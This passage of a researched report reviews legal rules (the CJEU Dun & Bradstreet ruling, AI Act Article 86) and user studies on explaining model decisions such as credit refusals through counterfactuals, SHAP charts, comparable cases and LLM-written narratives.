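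A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. This description of the model's weights was almost useless to her, because she still couldn't tell how Dun & Bradstreet had turned her age or address into a number, or what score she would have needed. The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

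An expert appointed by a court in Vienna concluded that she needed at least the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would receive the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the answer. Apart from this list, the expert was asking for something close to the table of contributions for the loan model.

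The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula alone doesn't meet this duty, and neither does a detailed account of every step. The court also cited official guidelines under which companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

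The judges were writing about complex formulas, so the ruling doesn't directly settle whether a lender could send its customers four coefficients. But the person who receives the explanation has to be able to understand it. Only about half of the participants in Xuan and colleagues' experiment could answer a simple question about a logistic model's coefficients, so a lender that sent only the coefficients would have trouble arguing that most customers could understand them.

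The judgment treats counterfactuals more favorably. Under it, the Vienna court could find that telling the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result is sufficiently transparent and intelligible, but the judgment does not require such an explanation.

A single counterfactual may still not be enough. Under the judgment, people must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. A letter that mentioned only an income of $70,000 would leave out the missed payment, the years in the job and the card balance. The Court of Justice of the European Union also says the right is mainly meant to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, whereas the most obvious use of a counterfactual is to meet the model's requirements next time. People have a separate right to see the data itself, which lets them check whether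 it is correct.

Companies can't avoid explaining a decision by calling the model a trade secret. If a company believes the explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. An Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access whenever access would compromise a trade secret, and the ruling found this incompatible with the GDPR.

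### When a person makes the final decision

The right in the Austrian case covers decisions made without human judgement. The EU's AI Act has a broader rule that also applies when, for instance, a loan officer bases a decision on a model's output. Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles the person affected to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organization that uses the system, such as the lender, must provide the explanation, even if another company built the system.

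The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, for a use other than critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, mentions employment, education and access to essential services among the listed fields. Credit scoring falls under essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which uses the text as of July 2026, the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

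Article 86's start date is not entirely clear. The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems on the list to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026.

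But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed specific provisions and didn't include Article 86. The wording favors the applicant, but it doesn't rule out the lender's argument.

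A lender with a very simple model could also argue that it isn't an AI system under the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with some autonomy, and it is debatable whether a fixed formula with four features qualifies. If it doesn't, Article 86 would not cover such models, even though they are the easiest to explain.

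### A letter to the refused applicant

The invented lender could give the applicant most of what they need in a short letter:

> We refused your application because your score was too low. We used four facts: your income ($45,000), one missed payment, two years in your current job, and a card balance of 60 percent of your limit. Compared with our average applicant, your income and card balance counted most against you. If nothing else had been different, we would have approved you with an income of at least $70,000, or with a card balance of 10 percent or less. We would also have approved you with an income of at least $57,500 and a balance of 35 percent or less.

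The list of facts lets the applicant spot an error. The comparison gives them the main reasons for the refusal and the baseline. They can then choose among three ways to qualify, which matters if they can't take on more work or can't afford to pay off the card.

The third option lies exactly halfway between the other two, so if the model is linear, the lender gives away nothing more about its weights by including it. Together, the three options show that $25,000 of income counts as much as 50 points of card balance, but not how much the missed payment or the years in the job count.

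The letter leaves the applicant at risk if they change jobs or the lender changes the model. The lender could reduce the first risk by adding a sentence explaining that changing jobs resets their years in the current job. It could reduce the second by promising to honor the figures for a fixed period, such as a year, which would be more useful to the applicant than a safety margin.

Upadhyay and colleagues always tested reason codes and counterfactuals separately, so their experiments can't show whether people would make good use of a letter containing both. Some applicants might still fixate on the first number they read. The most sensible precaution seems to be to put the reasons before the figures and offer more than one route, since people in the experiments planned more flexibly with reasons and succeeded more often with two counterfactuals than with reason codes.

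## Which comparisons and displays make weights usable?

The letter to the refused applicant contains no weights, but a lender might still want to show customers how much each feature counted, for example on a page where they can look up their score. Standardizing the coefficients would put them in common units, but the lender would also have to decide what to compare each number with, how many numbers to show, which features to use and what kind of chart to draw. Researchers have tested many of these choices, mostly with contributions or SHAP values.

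### Notes and examples

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, tested two additions to a list of feature contributions. Their 80 participants, aged 18 to 35, said they knew little about insurance or AI. They had to advise an imaginary customer about the price of insuring a car shared with her 21-year-old daughter. Everyone saw a set of cards, each showing a feature, its value and its SHAP value in euros. The SHAP value was green if the feature lowered the price and red if it raised it.

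Some participants also saw three kinds of notes. An introduction explained how the system estimated the price, which information it used and how to read the cards. On each card, an insurance expert explained how that feature can affect prices in general. An extra card said that the system asked for the customer's gender only to address her correctly and did not use it to estimate the price.

Other participants could sort the cards, for instance to put the features a customer can change at the top, and look up what the price would be with a different value for a feature. In one example, a customer who would pay €187.22 could see that the price would be €143.91 with a Citroën Saxo and €236.81 with a Mercedes.

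A third group had both additions and a fourth had neither. Participants could still see the screen while they judged 22 statements about, for example, whether a feature affected Marianne's price or whether it would probably have a different effect for someone else.

| Shown with the contributions | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Notes | 15.90 | 4.57 |
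| Exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Notes and exploration | 15.05 | 4.79 |

The two groups with notes averaged 1.15 more correct answers than the two groups without them, which was just short of significant (p = .06). Notes also raised satisfaction by 0.72 points, a clearly significant increase. Exploration raised satisfaction by a significant 0.42 points but didn't improve understanding. Combining notes and exploration brought no significant gain beyond their separate effects.

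The experiment had only 20 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show which of the three notes helped. The notes may have given away some of the answers, because some statements were about which information the system used and the introduction listed it, so the experiment is a doubtful test of whether the notes helped people understand the contributions. But a lender still has good reason to include the notes, because customers want this information and can't get it from the contributions alone.

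Bove and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues had the opposite result for exploration, which improved understanding but not satisfaction, and took people longer. Bove and colleagues suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any attempt at it pleases them. The displays also differed in that Cheng's participants could move sliders and watch the explanation change.

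### Giving people control

Interactive displays usually give people more information than fixed ones, so it is hard to tell whether having control or having more information helped. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to keep the information equal in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026). Their 64 participants were students of technical subjects, about half in computer science, so they probably found the task easier than most lay users would.

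The students had 30 minutes to work out how a model sorted cases into two classes. The features had only letters for names, so nobody could rely on what they knew about loans or houses. Only three of the five features mattered. Students could click a button as often as they liked, and each click produced ten counterfactuals for the selected case.

The three groups differed in who controlled the settings for the counterfactual search, which determined how readily the software would alter each feature. In one group, these settings never changed. In another, the software varied them randomly and sometimes excluded a feature altogether. In the third, students chose the settings with sliders.

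| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Student's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Felt understanding (of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Students with sliders looked at more cases and counterfactuals than students with fixed settings, but they did no better on the test. They also found the task more demanding and frustrating, and felt they understood the model less. They excluded features more than twice as often as the random settings did, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task.

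The groups were small and most scores were fairly high, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The groups also saw slightly different information, because a student who excluded a feature no longer saw what changing it would do.

The sliders in this experiment adjusted the software that searched for counterfactuals, not the features of a case, and most people would never want to control that software. A refused applicant would have more use for a calculator that shows the decision for any income or card balance they enter. The people who edited hotel reviews could see the effect of each change in a similar way.

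### Starting from a known case

People who value houses for a living seldom start from an average. They find a similar house that has recently sold, then adjust its price for each difference. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, turned this method into an explanation. The calculation is

estimate = known price + sum of (weight × difference in the feature)

In one of the paper's examples, the house to be valued has 1,500 more square feet than the known house, but its build quality is two grades lower. At $70,000 per thousand square feet, the extra space adds 1.5 × $70,000 = $105,000. At $30,000 per grade, the lower quality subtracts $60,000. The adjustment is therefore +$45,000, so if the known house sold for $500,000, the estimate is $545,000. (The paper gives $135,000 for the space and $65,000 for the total adjustment, but these are arithmetic mistakes.)

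Each adjustment is a contribution measured against a real house. People can picture that house and know its price, which should help with the problem Hsee identified, that people can't judge an unfamiliar number by itself. They also need to consider only the features that differ between the two houses.

The method is harder to apply to a complex model, in which the value of another square foot depends on the house. One solution, which Zhang and colleagues call a linear adjustment, is to use LIME to find the weights near the known house and apply them to the whole difference between the two houses. Suppose a model adds $70 per square foot up to 2,000 square feet and $40 per square foot after that. If the known house has 1,500 square feet and the other has 3,000, a linear adjustment adds 1,500 × $70 = $105,000, but the model would add only 500 × $70 + 1,000 × $40 = $75,000.

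A traced adjustment follows the model more closely. The software builds a series of imaginary houses between the known house and the one to be valued, ideally changing one feature at each step. It fits the price of each step to the model's predictions and penalizes paths that change many features at once, change the same feature twice, reverse direction or take very uneven steps. These penalties make the path easier to read, but Zhang and colleagues found that stronger penalties also make it less faithful to the model. As with SHAP, the size of a step can depend on the order of the changes, and the user sees only one order.

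One of the paper's screenshots shows a known house that sold for $600,000. Reducing its floor area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by $76,800, improving its condition by one grade adds $2,800, and cutting its distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles adds $44,800. The result is about $570,700. A second known house gives $662,300, and an average weighted by similarity gives a final estimate of $620,200.

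The step for distance looks wrong, since few buyers would pay $44,800 to be a few hundred feet closer to downtown. Someone who saw only the model's average weight for distance could not notice this.

The final estimate also differs greatly from the model's own prediction of $504,600 for this house. The model had underpriced both known houses, by about 8 and 11 percent. Because the method starts from their actual selling prices, it corrects some of the model's local errors, which an ordinary explanation of the model's prediction can't do.

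### Do adjusted cases help people?

Zhang and colleagues tested four displays with 330 people recruited online, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Everyone saw one to four similar cases with known values. One group saw only these cases, one also saw the weights of a linear regression, one also saw linear adjustments and one also saw traced adjustments. For each estimate, people gave a range they were 90 percent sure contained the true value, and the researchers used its midpoint to measure the error.

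People who saw traced adjustments made significantly smaller errors than people who saw the other displays, and gave narrower ranges. The other three groups did not differ significantly, so people who saw the regression weights did not do significantly better than people who saw only the similar cases. Errors were smaller with two cases than with one, but larger with four than with three.

This was a hard test for the regression weights because the researchers fitted the regression only to the similar cases, and four houses are too few to determine the weights of six features. The weights could therefore be strange. In an earlier study with 25 people, one student pointed out that the regression had put a large weight on education for someone with 25 years of work experience, when an employer would hardly care about their degree. A lender's coefficients, fitted to thousands of loans, would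 be much more stable.

It is also unclear how much the traced adjustments improved people's understanding. In tests without people, they produced the most accurate estimates of the four methods, so participants could have done better by copying the number on the screen. Some students in the earlier study said they did something like this. One checked that each adjustment went in a sensible direction and then followed the final price. Another stopped opening the individual steps after a few practice cases. Several found the steps overwhelming. In the main experiment, people did not rate any display as significantly more helpful or easier to use than the others.

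Zhang and colleagues interviewed five real estate professionals, who are among the method's intended users. They liked seeing one change at a time because that is how they work. But one warned that the houses along the path are imaginary and have never been sold, so their prices are unreliable. The researchers don't recommend the method to lay users for everyday tasks.

A simpler version could still suit the invented lender. Suppose the lender approved someone who earns $60,000, has missed no payments, has spent two years in the job and carries a balance of 40 percent. That person scores +0.8. From that score, the refused applicant loses 0.6 points for earning $15,000 less, 0.8 for the missed payment and 0.4 for the higher balance, which gives a score of −1. Because the model is linear, linear and traced adjustments are the same and the order of the steps doesn't matter.

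The lender would have to choose the approved person carefully, because the choice affects which factor seems to explain the refusal. Debt would seem to be the reason if that person had the same income but no missed payments and a lower card balance, whereas pay would seem to be the reason if they had a much higher income. The lender would also have to protect that person's privacy, perhaps by inventing a typical approved applicant.

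### Fewer numbers, or numbers in stages

In the apartment experiments, people predicted the model's output well when shown two coefficients and badly when shown eight. Using fewer features would leave people fewer numbers to read, but it may make the model less accurate.

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) looked for a compromise between linear and additive models. Linear models with few features take the least mental effort to read but are the least accurate, while full additive models are the most accurate but have curves that take the most effort to read. COGAM simplifies these curves to reduce the effort while keeping most of the accuracy.

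To measure how hard a chart is to read, the researchers estimated the number of "visual chunks" in it and calibrated that estimate against how long people took to read it, according to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article by their university. They then compared COGAM with the other two kinds of model in a controlled study, measuring mental effort, how well people remembered the explanations and whether they could apply them to new cases. They found that COGAM reduced mental effort.

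The number of features is therefore only part of the problem. A lender's customers would find four curves with several bends each harder to use than four weights. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) later studied properties that can make these curves seem complex, such as the number of peaks and troughs.

Another approach, described in *Incremental XAI* (2024), is to start with a basic set of weights for typical cases and then add a few changes for special ones. Suppose a lender's model gives income a weight of 0.04 per thousand dollars for most applicants but 0.03 for the self-employed, whose income varies more. Two complete lists, each with an intercept and four weights, would contain ten numbers, while a basic list plus one change, "subtract 0.01 from the income weight if self-employed", would contain six.

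In the user studies, people quickly understood both these explanations and a single list for all cases. They found these explanations as easy to recall as separate lists for different groups of cases, which match the model more closely than a single list can. They remembered them better than explanations that change with every case, such as LIME's. This makes sense because a loan officer can't learn a set of numbers that changes with every applicant. A refused applicant reads only one explanation and has less need to remember it.

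### Features people can understand

Shortening the list does little good if people don't know what the features are. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing features partly for how well people understood them, using datasets on customers who might leave a telephone company and on the physical signs of smoking.

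About 30 people rated how well they understood each feature. The researchers shortlisted the eight or nine features most useful for prediction and trained a model on the five that people understood best. For comparison, they trained a second model on the five most useful for prediction. In the smoking data, the first model used age and weight instead of serum creatinine and Gtp, a liver enzyme.

Using the understandable features instead of the most useful ones barely changed balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each of the two outcomes. It was 75.3 percent with the understandable features and 75.4 percent with the most useful ones in the telephone data, and 75.5 and 75.4 percent in the smoking data. Cutting the list to five features lowered accuracy considerably in the smoking data, where models with all 24 features averaged 83.1 percent. It did not lower accuracy in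 the telephone data, where models with all 19 features averaged 73.3 percent, though the researchers had not tuned the models with the full lists.

They then turned the SHAP values of both models into short sentences, which 59 people rated one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Understandable features raised the average rating by only 1.03 points for the telephone data and 0.08 for smoking, and neither difference was significant. But when another 60 people saw two explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better, they picked the one with understandable features about 62 percent of the time for the telephone data and 67 percent for smoking, significantly more often than chance.

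The two results may fit together because the difference between "weight" and "serum creatinine", like the number of entries in Hsee's music dictionaries, is easier to judge when people see both. A customer gets only one explanation, though, so the separate ratings are closer to real life. Also, Rossberg and colleagues measured only whether people felt they understood, and people in other experiments often misjudged their own understanding.

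Their ratings of individual features suggest an easier improvement. People gave "hearing (right)" a low rating even though hearing is a familiar idea, and the researchers suspect that the unit of measurement was the problem. A lender could replace "card balance (percent of limit)" with "how much of your card limit you have used" without changing the model.

### Weights with a surprising sign

People can understand a feature and still be confused by its weight. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied this in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, using logistic models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The models treat "problems" as a sign of a positive review because satisfied customers write phrases such as "without any problems". They treat "fit" as a sign of a negative review because customers expect a car part to fit and tend to mention it only when it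 doesn't.

The 300 participants each saw four surprising words. For each word, they had to say whether it pointed to a positive or negative review, suggest how reviewers might use it that way, and decide whether the AI should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the last question was always yes, because the model became significantly less accurate without the word.

Without any help, people judged the direction correctly only 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They got both the direction and the last question right 25 percent of the time. Other groups had one or two of these aids:

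- a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive or negative
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- common phrases from positive and negative reviews, such as "no more problems" and "problems with"

The pie chart helped people judge the direction, which is unsurprising since it practically contains the answer. People who saw only the pie chart had trouble suggesting how reviewers might use the word, and they didn't find the chart significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no aid. People who saw reviews or phrases were better at suggesting realistic uses. Combining the pie chart with reviews or phrases gave the best results and also improved people's opinions of the system. None of the aids made people more confident or increased the effort they reported.

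Qu and colleagues also found a way to predict which weights people will find counterintuitive. They had a language model label the sentiment of 600 words, and its labels closely matched people's intuitions (a correlation of 0.91). A lender could use the same method to find features whose weights contradict what most customers expect, then write a note for each one before publishing the list.

But a pie chart can't explain every surprising sign. It works for "problems" because most reviews containing the word are positive. In the apartment experiments, the number of rooms had a negative weight, but a chart would probably show that apartments with more rooms cost more. This would make the weight look even more like a mistake. In the diabetes example, a chart would show no relationship between breakfast and the disease. For these features, people need a note about the other features involved,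 such as the glucose reading.

People can also accept a surprising weight too readily. Qu and colleagues cite a well-known model in which pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. If those patients survived because doctors treated them more urgently, a chart of survival rates would support the weight, but a hospital that sent them home based on the model would endanger them.

### Charts, colors and reference values

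*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six displays using the same model and the same seven loan scenarios. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and favored men. Six scenarios showed one applicant each. The other showed a man and a woman who were identical except for sex, and the model approved only one of them. The full study had 818 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and about 75 people saw each display.

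After each scenario, people answered questions about what the model would decide, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. They also rated how much they trusted the model and whether they thought it was fair. In the table, higher numbers mean better understanding, more perceived bias and more trust.

| Display | What people see | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
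|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars to the left and right, with a table of values | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Stacked arrows from a base value to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions in a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A colored table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | A graph for each feature of how the prediction would change | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
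| Anchors | An if-then rule with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The four displays that state each contribution did much better than the two that leave people to work it out. The comparison puts those two at a disadvantage, as Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge for the graphs, because the questions were mainly about the size and direction of contributions. If the questions had been about what would happen with a different income, the graphs might well have done best.

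A follow-up experiment gives better evidence because both groups saw the same graphs, but only one group could also see the exact contributions by moving the mouse over them. Access to these numbers raised understanding by 0.68 standard deviations, so the average person with them did better than about 75 percent of people without them. Adding numbers to a graph therefore helps people who want to know how much a feature counted.

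People said color was especially useful and bars and printed values helped, but they had less use for numbered axes. Some found SHAP's colors confusing because it uses red for contributions that raise the output, and here a higher output meant a better chance of a loan. The insurance cards in the experiment by Bove and colleagues used red for contributions that raised the price, which was bad for the customer. Colors should probably show whether a contribution is good or bad for the reader, not whether its value is positive or negative.

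Very few people found SHAP's baseline, the "base value," useful. But none of the questions required it, since people could see which bar was longest without knowing where the bars started. The charts' wording may also have contributed to the result. "Base value = 0.638" means little to most people, and "the average applicant has a 64 percent chance of approval" would probably mean more.

A range bar, like those in the study by Rawshan and colleagues, is another kind of reference value. It lets an applicant see that a card balance of 60 percent is high compared with other people's. Everyone in that study had the bars, so the study can't show how much they helped. In 2020, Gomez and colleagues proposed a more detailed version that shows how common each value is in the data. Bove and colleagues note that this version wasn't evaluated, so it is unclear whether it helps lay users.

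### Clearer displays and trust

In the comparison of six displays, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a modest correlation of −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias against women. People who understood the model were more likely to notice the bias, and those who did trusted the model less. When the researchers controlled for perceived bias, understanding no longer had a significant effect on trust.

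The follow-up experiments support this explanation. Adding the exact contributions to the graphs made people see more bias and trust the model less. In another experiment, the researchers kept the same display but used a model trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. Trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations. Some participants still considered the fairer model discriminatory, apparently just because sex and age were listed. A lender that shows a feature with a weight near zero may therefore need a note like the one on Marianne's gender card.

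The last experiment used the same biased model and compared two versions of the same chart. One was simple and had no axes. The other had axes and showed an extra graph when people hovered over a feature. People who saw the more complicated version noticed less bias and trusted the model more, by 0.20 standard deviations, although both groups understood the individual decisions almost equally well. A lender could therefore win some trust for an unfair model just by adding graphs, so customers' trust is a poor measure of whether a display is good.

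## Do written explanations and conversation help people understand weights?

Instead of improving a chart, a lender could have a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, describe the numbers in plain sentences or answer customers' questions about them. The insurance customers described earlier were more satisfied when the contributions came with written notes. A language model can write such notes for each customer in seconds, but a lender that sends thousands will probably not have a person check each one.

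### How a language model turns numbers into sentences

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A program calculates the SHAP values for a prediction, ranks the features by the size of those values, and gives the language model a prompt containing the top features and other information about the task.

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that does this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes a table of SHAP values and an image of the chart. Developers can add plain names for the features, descriptions of their units, the purpose of the model, the language to write in, and whether the reader is a layperson or an expert.

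For the invented lender, the prompt would need to specify that the card balance is a percentage of the card's limit and that the contributions are relative to the average applicant. The language model could then write, "Your card balance is 60 percent of your limit, compared with 30 percent for our average applicant, and this lowered your score by 0.6 points."

Dwiyanti and colleagues found that the language model also sometimes confused two symbols on SHAP charts, one for the predictive model's average output and one for its output in the case being explained. The refused applicant might then be told that their chance of repaying is 73 percent, the figure for the lender's average applicant, when it is 27 percent. The package now defines the symbols in every prompt and states that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

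*How good is my story?* (2024) notes that language models also add context and reasoning from general knowledge, some of which can't be checked against the SHAP values. In one example from *ContextualSHAP*, a patient's high level of GGT, a liver enzyme, raised the predicted risk of liver disease. The written explanation mentions liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The prediction model had only blood tests, age and sex, so it had no information about the patient's drinking. A doctor would recognize alcohol as one possible cause, but a patient could think the model had detected it.

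Software can catch some errors in written explanations of SHAP values. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model reads the explanation and lists the rank, sign and value stated for each feature. A simple program compares the list with the SHAP table, and a language model turns any mismatches into feedback for correcting the text.

This check would catch a sentence claiming that a high card balance had raised the applicant's score, but it would miss the remark about alcohol because the table contains nothing to compare it with. In the diabetes example, a large breakfast counts as evidence against the disease only because it explains a high glucose reading. A language model might instead write that a good breakfast keeps blood sugar stable, which would sound sensible and pass the check but be the wrong explanation.

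### Do people understand the text better?

Dwiyanti and colleagues tested their package with five laypeople and two doctors, who rated three explanations of a model that predicts liver disease. The table shows their average ratings of how understandable the explanations were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | SHAP chart | Chart with generic text | Chart with contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
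| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

The average for the chart alone leaves out a question about combining text and pictures. Without that question, the laypeople's averages are 1.55, 2.5 and 3.2, so the order stays the same. Five people are too few to show how large the benefit is, and nobody tested whether they had understood. Laypeople's confidence that they had followed the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 with the chart to 3.8 with the contextual text, but some of that confidence may have been misplaced.

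*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) provides better evidence because it tested comprehension. In a credit scoring task, people who read stories based on SHAP values answered significantly more questions correctly than people who saw only the SHAP values. Over 90 percent of the laypeople surveyed also found the stories convincing, but this is weaker evidence of understanding because people can find a story convincing even when it is wrong.

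People may simply prefer reading text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared two attribution methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1, among medical students and the general public. People said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 had an advantage only when it was presented as text and SHAP as a chart, so they concluded that the preference was mainly for text.

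### How people fill the gaps

Even a clear explanation leaves some questions unanswered, and the 2024 experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues showed that people often answer those questions anyway. To find out how, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator* (2026). The participants had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning.

The interviews were about a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit limit using six features. Approval required a score of at least 50, and an applicant called Alex had scored 31. Participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time: a chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual giving the smallest changes that would get Alex approved, and a set of curves showing how his score would change with each feature.

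For each explanation, participants had to say which three features mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, whether a higher value would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No explanation contained the answers to all four questions. Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead made assumptions about how it worked.

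| Explanation | Assumption | People (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | A contribution's sign and size show what changing the feature would do | 4 |
| SHAP chart | The signs show which way to change the features for a better score | 3 |
| Counterfactual | The features it changes are the most important | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 4 |
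| Curves | The size or shape of a curve shows how important the feature is | 9 |
| Curves | The position on the curve shows what the current value contributed | 6 |
| Curves | The same trends apply to other applicants | 9 |

One participant saw three negative contributions and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". The invented lender's applicant could make the same mistake, since both their income and their card balance count against them compared with the average applicant. Raising their income would help, but raising their card balance would lower the score further. In a linear model, they could avoid this mistake by checking whether each value is above or below the average. That check might not work for Alex, because in a neural network increasing a feature's value can help up to a point and then hurt.

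Some of the assumptions are reasonable for simpler models. The invented lender's curves would be straight lines with the same slopes for every applicant, so people could correctly apply them to other applicants. Alex's explanations didn't include the type of model. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because people need to know details that the explanation leaves out before they can tell what follows from it.

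Participants then saw all three explanations together, which gave them enough information to answer every question. Many still relied on the explanation they found most intuitive. One participant had judged importance from the curves. When the SHAP chart seemed to show the same thing, they took this as proof that their method was valid.

A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct the mistakes either. After reading about SHAP values, one participant still thought the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had given the right information about importance but hadn't explained why the counterfactual couldn't provide it.

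### Telling people what an explanation can't show

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a different chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When someone asks a question, a language model identifies what they want to know and uses the researchers' notes to check whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. The notes describe the purpose of each type of explanation, how the software produces it, and what people can't conclude from it.

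If the explanation contains the answer, the chatbot gives it. Otherwise, it says why the explanation can't answer the question, then shows a different explanation that can. For example, someone looking at the curves might ask which feature matters most. The chatbot explains that each curve varies one feature while holding the others fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to the current score. It then shows the SHAP values. Ordinary software calculates all the numbers and draws the charts, which reduces the risk that the language model will make them up.

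The researchers tested this online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP charts or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group also had a chatbot that told them when the explanation couldn't answer a question but didn't offer a different explanation. A third group had the full Explanation Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants.

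Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | SHAP chart: questions it answered | SHAP chart: questions it didn't answer | Curves: questions they didn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
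| Explanation only | 67.6 | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Chatbot that states limits | 79.2 | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| Explanation Navigator | 80.4 | 65.7 | 60.6 |

(The paper also gives overall scores, but two of those for the SHAP chart don't match this breakdown.)

Without a chatbot, people did no better than chance (about 28 percent) at recognizing what the SHAP chart left out. A chatbot that stated these limits improved scores significantly, and one that also offered a suitable explanation improved them significantly more. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a second explanation makes the limits of the first clearer by contrast.

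People with a chatbot also scored higher on the questions that the explanation did answer. These scores would have fallen if people had simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. With the curves, the Explanation Navigator raised these scores by 13.4 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. The extra time may have contributed, because people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and those without one spent 10.

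The experiment had no group that used an ordinary chatbot, which offers other explanations without stating limits. The evidence that such a chatbot isn't enough comes only from the nine interviews. Participants also took the test soon after practicing, and it measured how well they understood the explanations, not whether they made better decisions.

It is also unclear how many people would use such a chatbot by choice. Participants had to ask at least ten questions in total and asked 11 or 12 on average, so few did much more than the study required. Without that requirement, a refused applicant might ask one question or none.

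The results are another reason not to rely on ratings. The Explanation Navigator more than doubled people's ability to recognize what the SHAP chart left out, but had no significant effect on how easy they found the chart to understand. When the chatbot only stated the limits, people rated the same chart as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. A lender that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction might remove the warnings.

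More than three-quarters of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond what the explanation could answer. With the SHAP chart, the most common of these questions were about what the applicant could change. This supports giving refused applicants a counterfactual as well as reasons, as in the letter suggested earlier.

### What clinicians do with explanations

Clinicians know what the features mean, but most have no training in machine learning, and they too have trouble with SHAP values. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, about patients with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians may not understand the values well enough without an additional verbal explanation. In *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians rated the clarity of explanations 8.09 on average when a language model had turned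 the SHAP data into plain language, compared with 6.39 for the baseline system.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, also found that a system's advice influenced healthcare workers' judgement more when the system explained it. But this doesn't show that their diagnoses improved.

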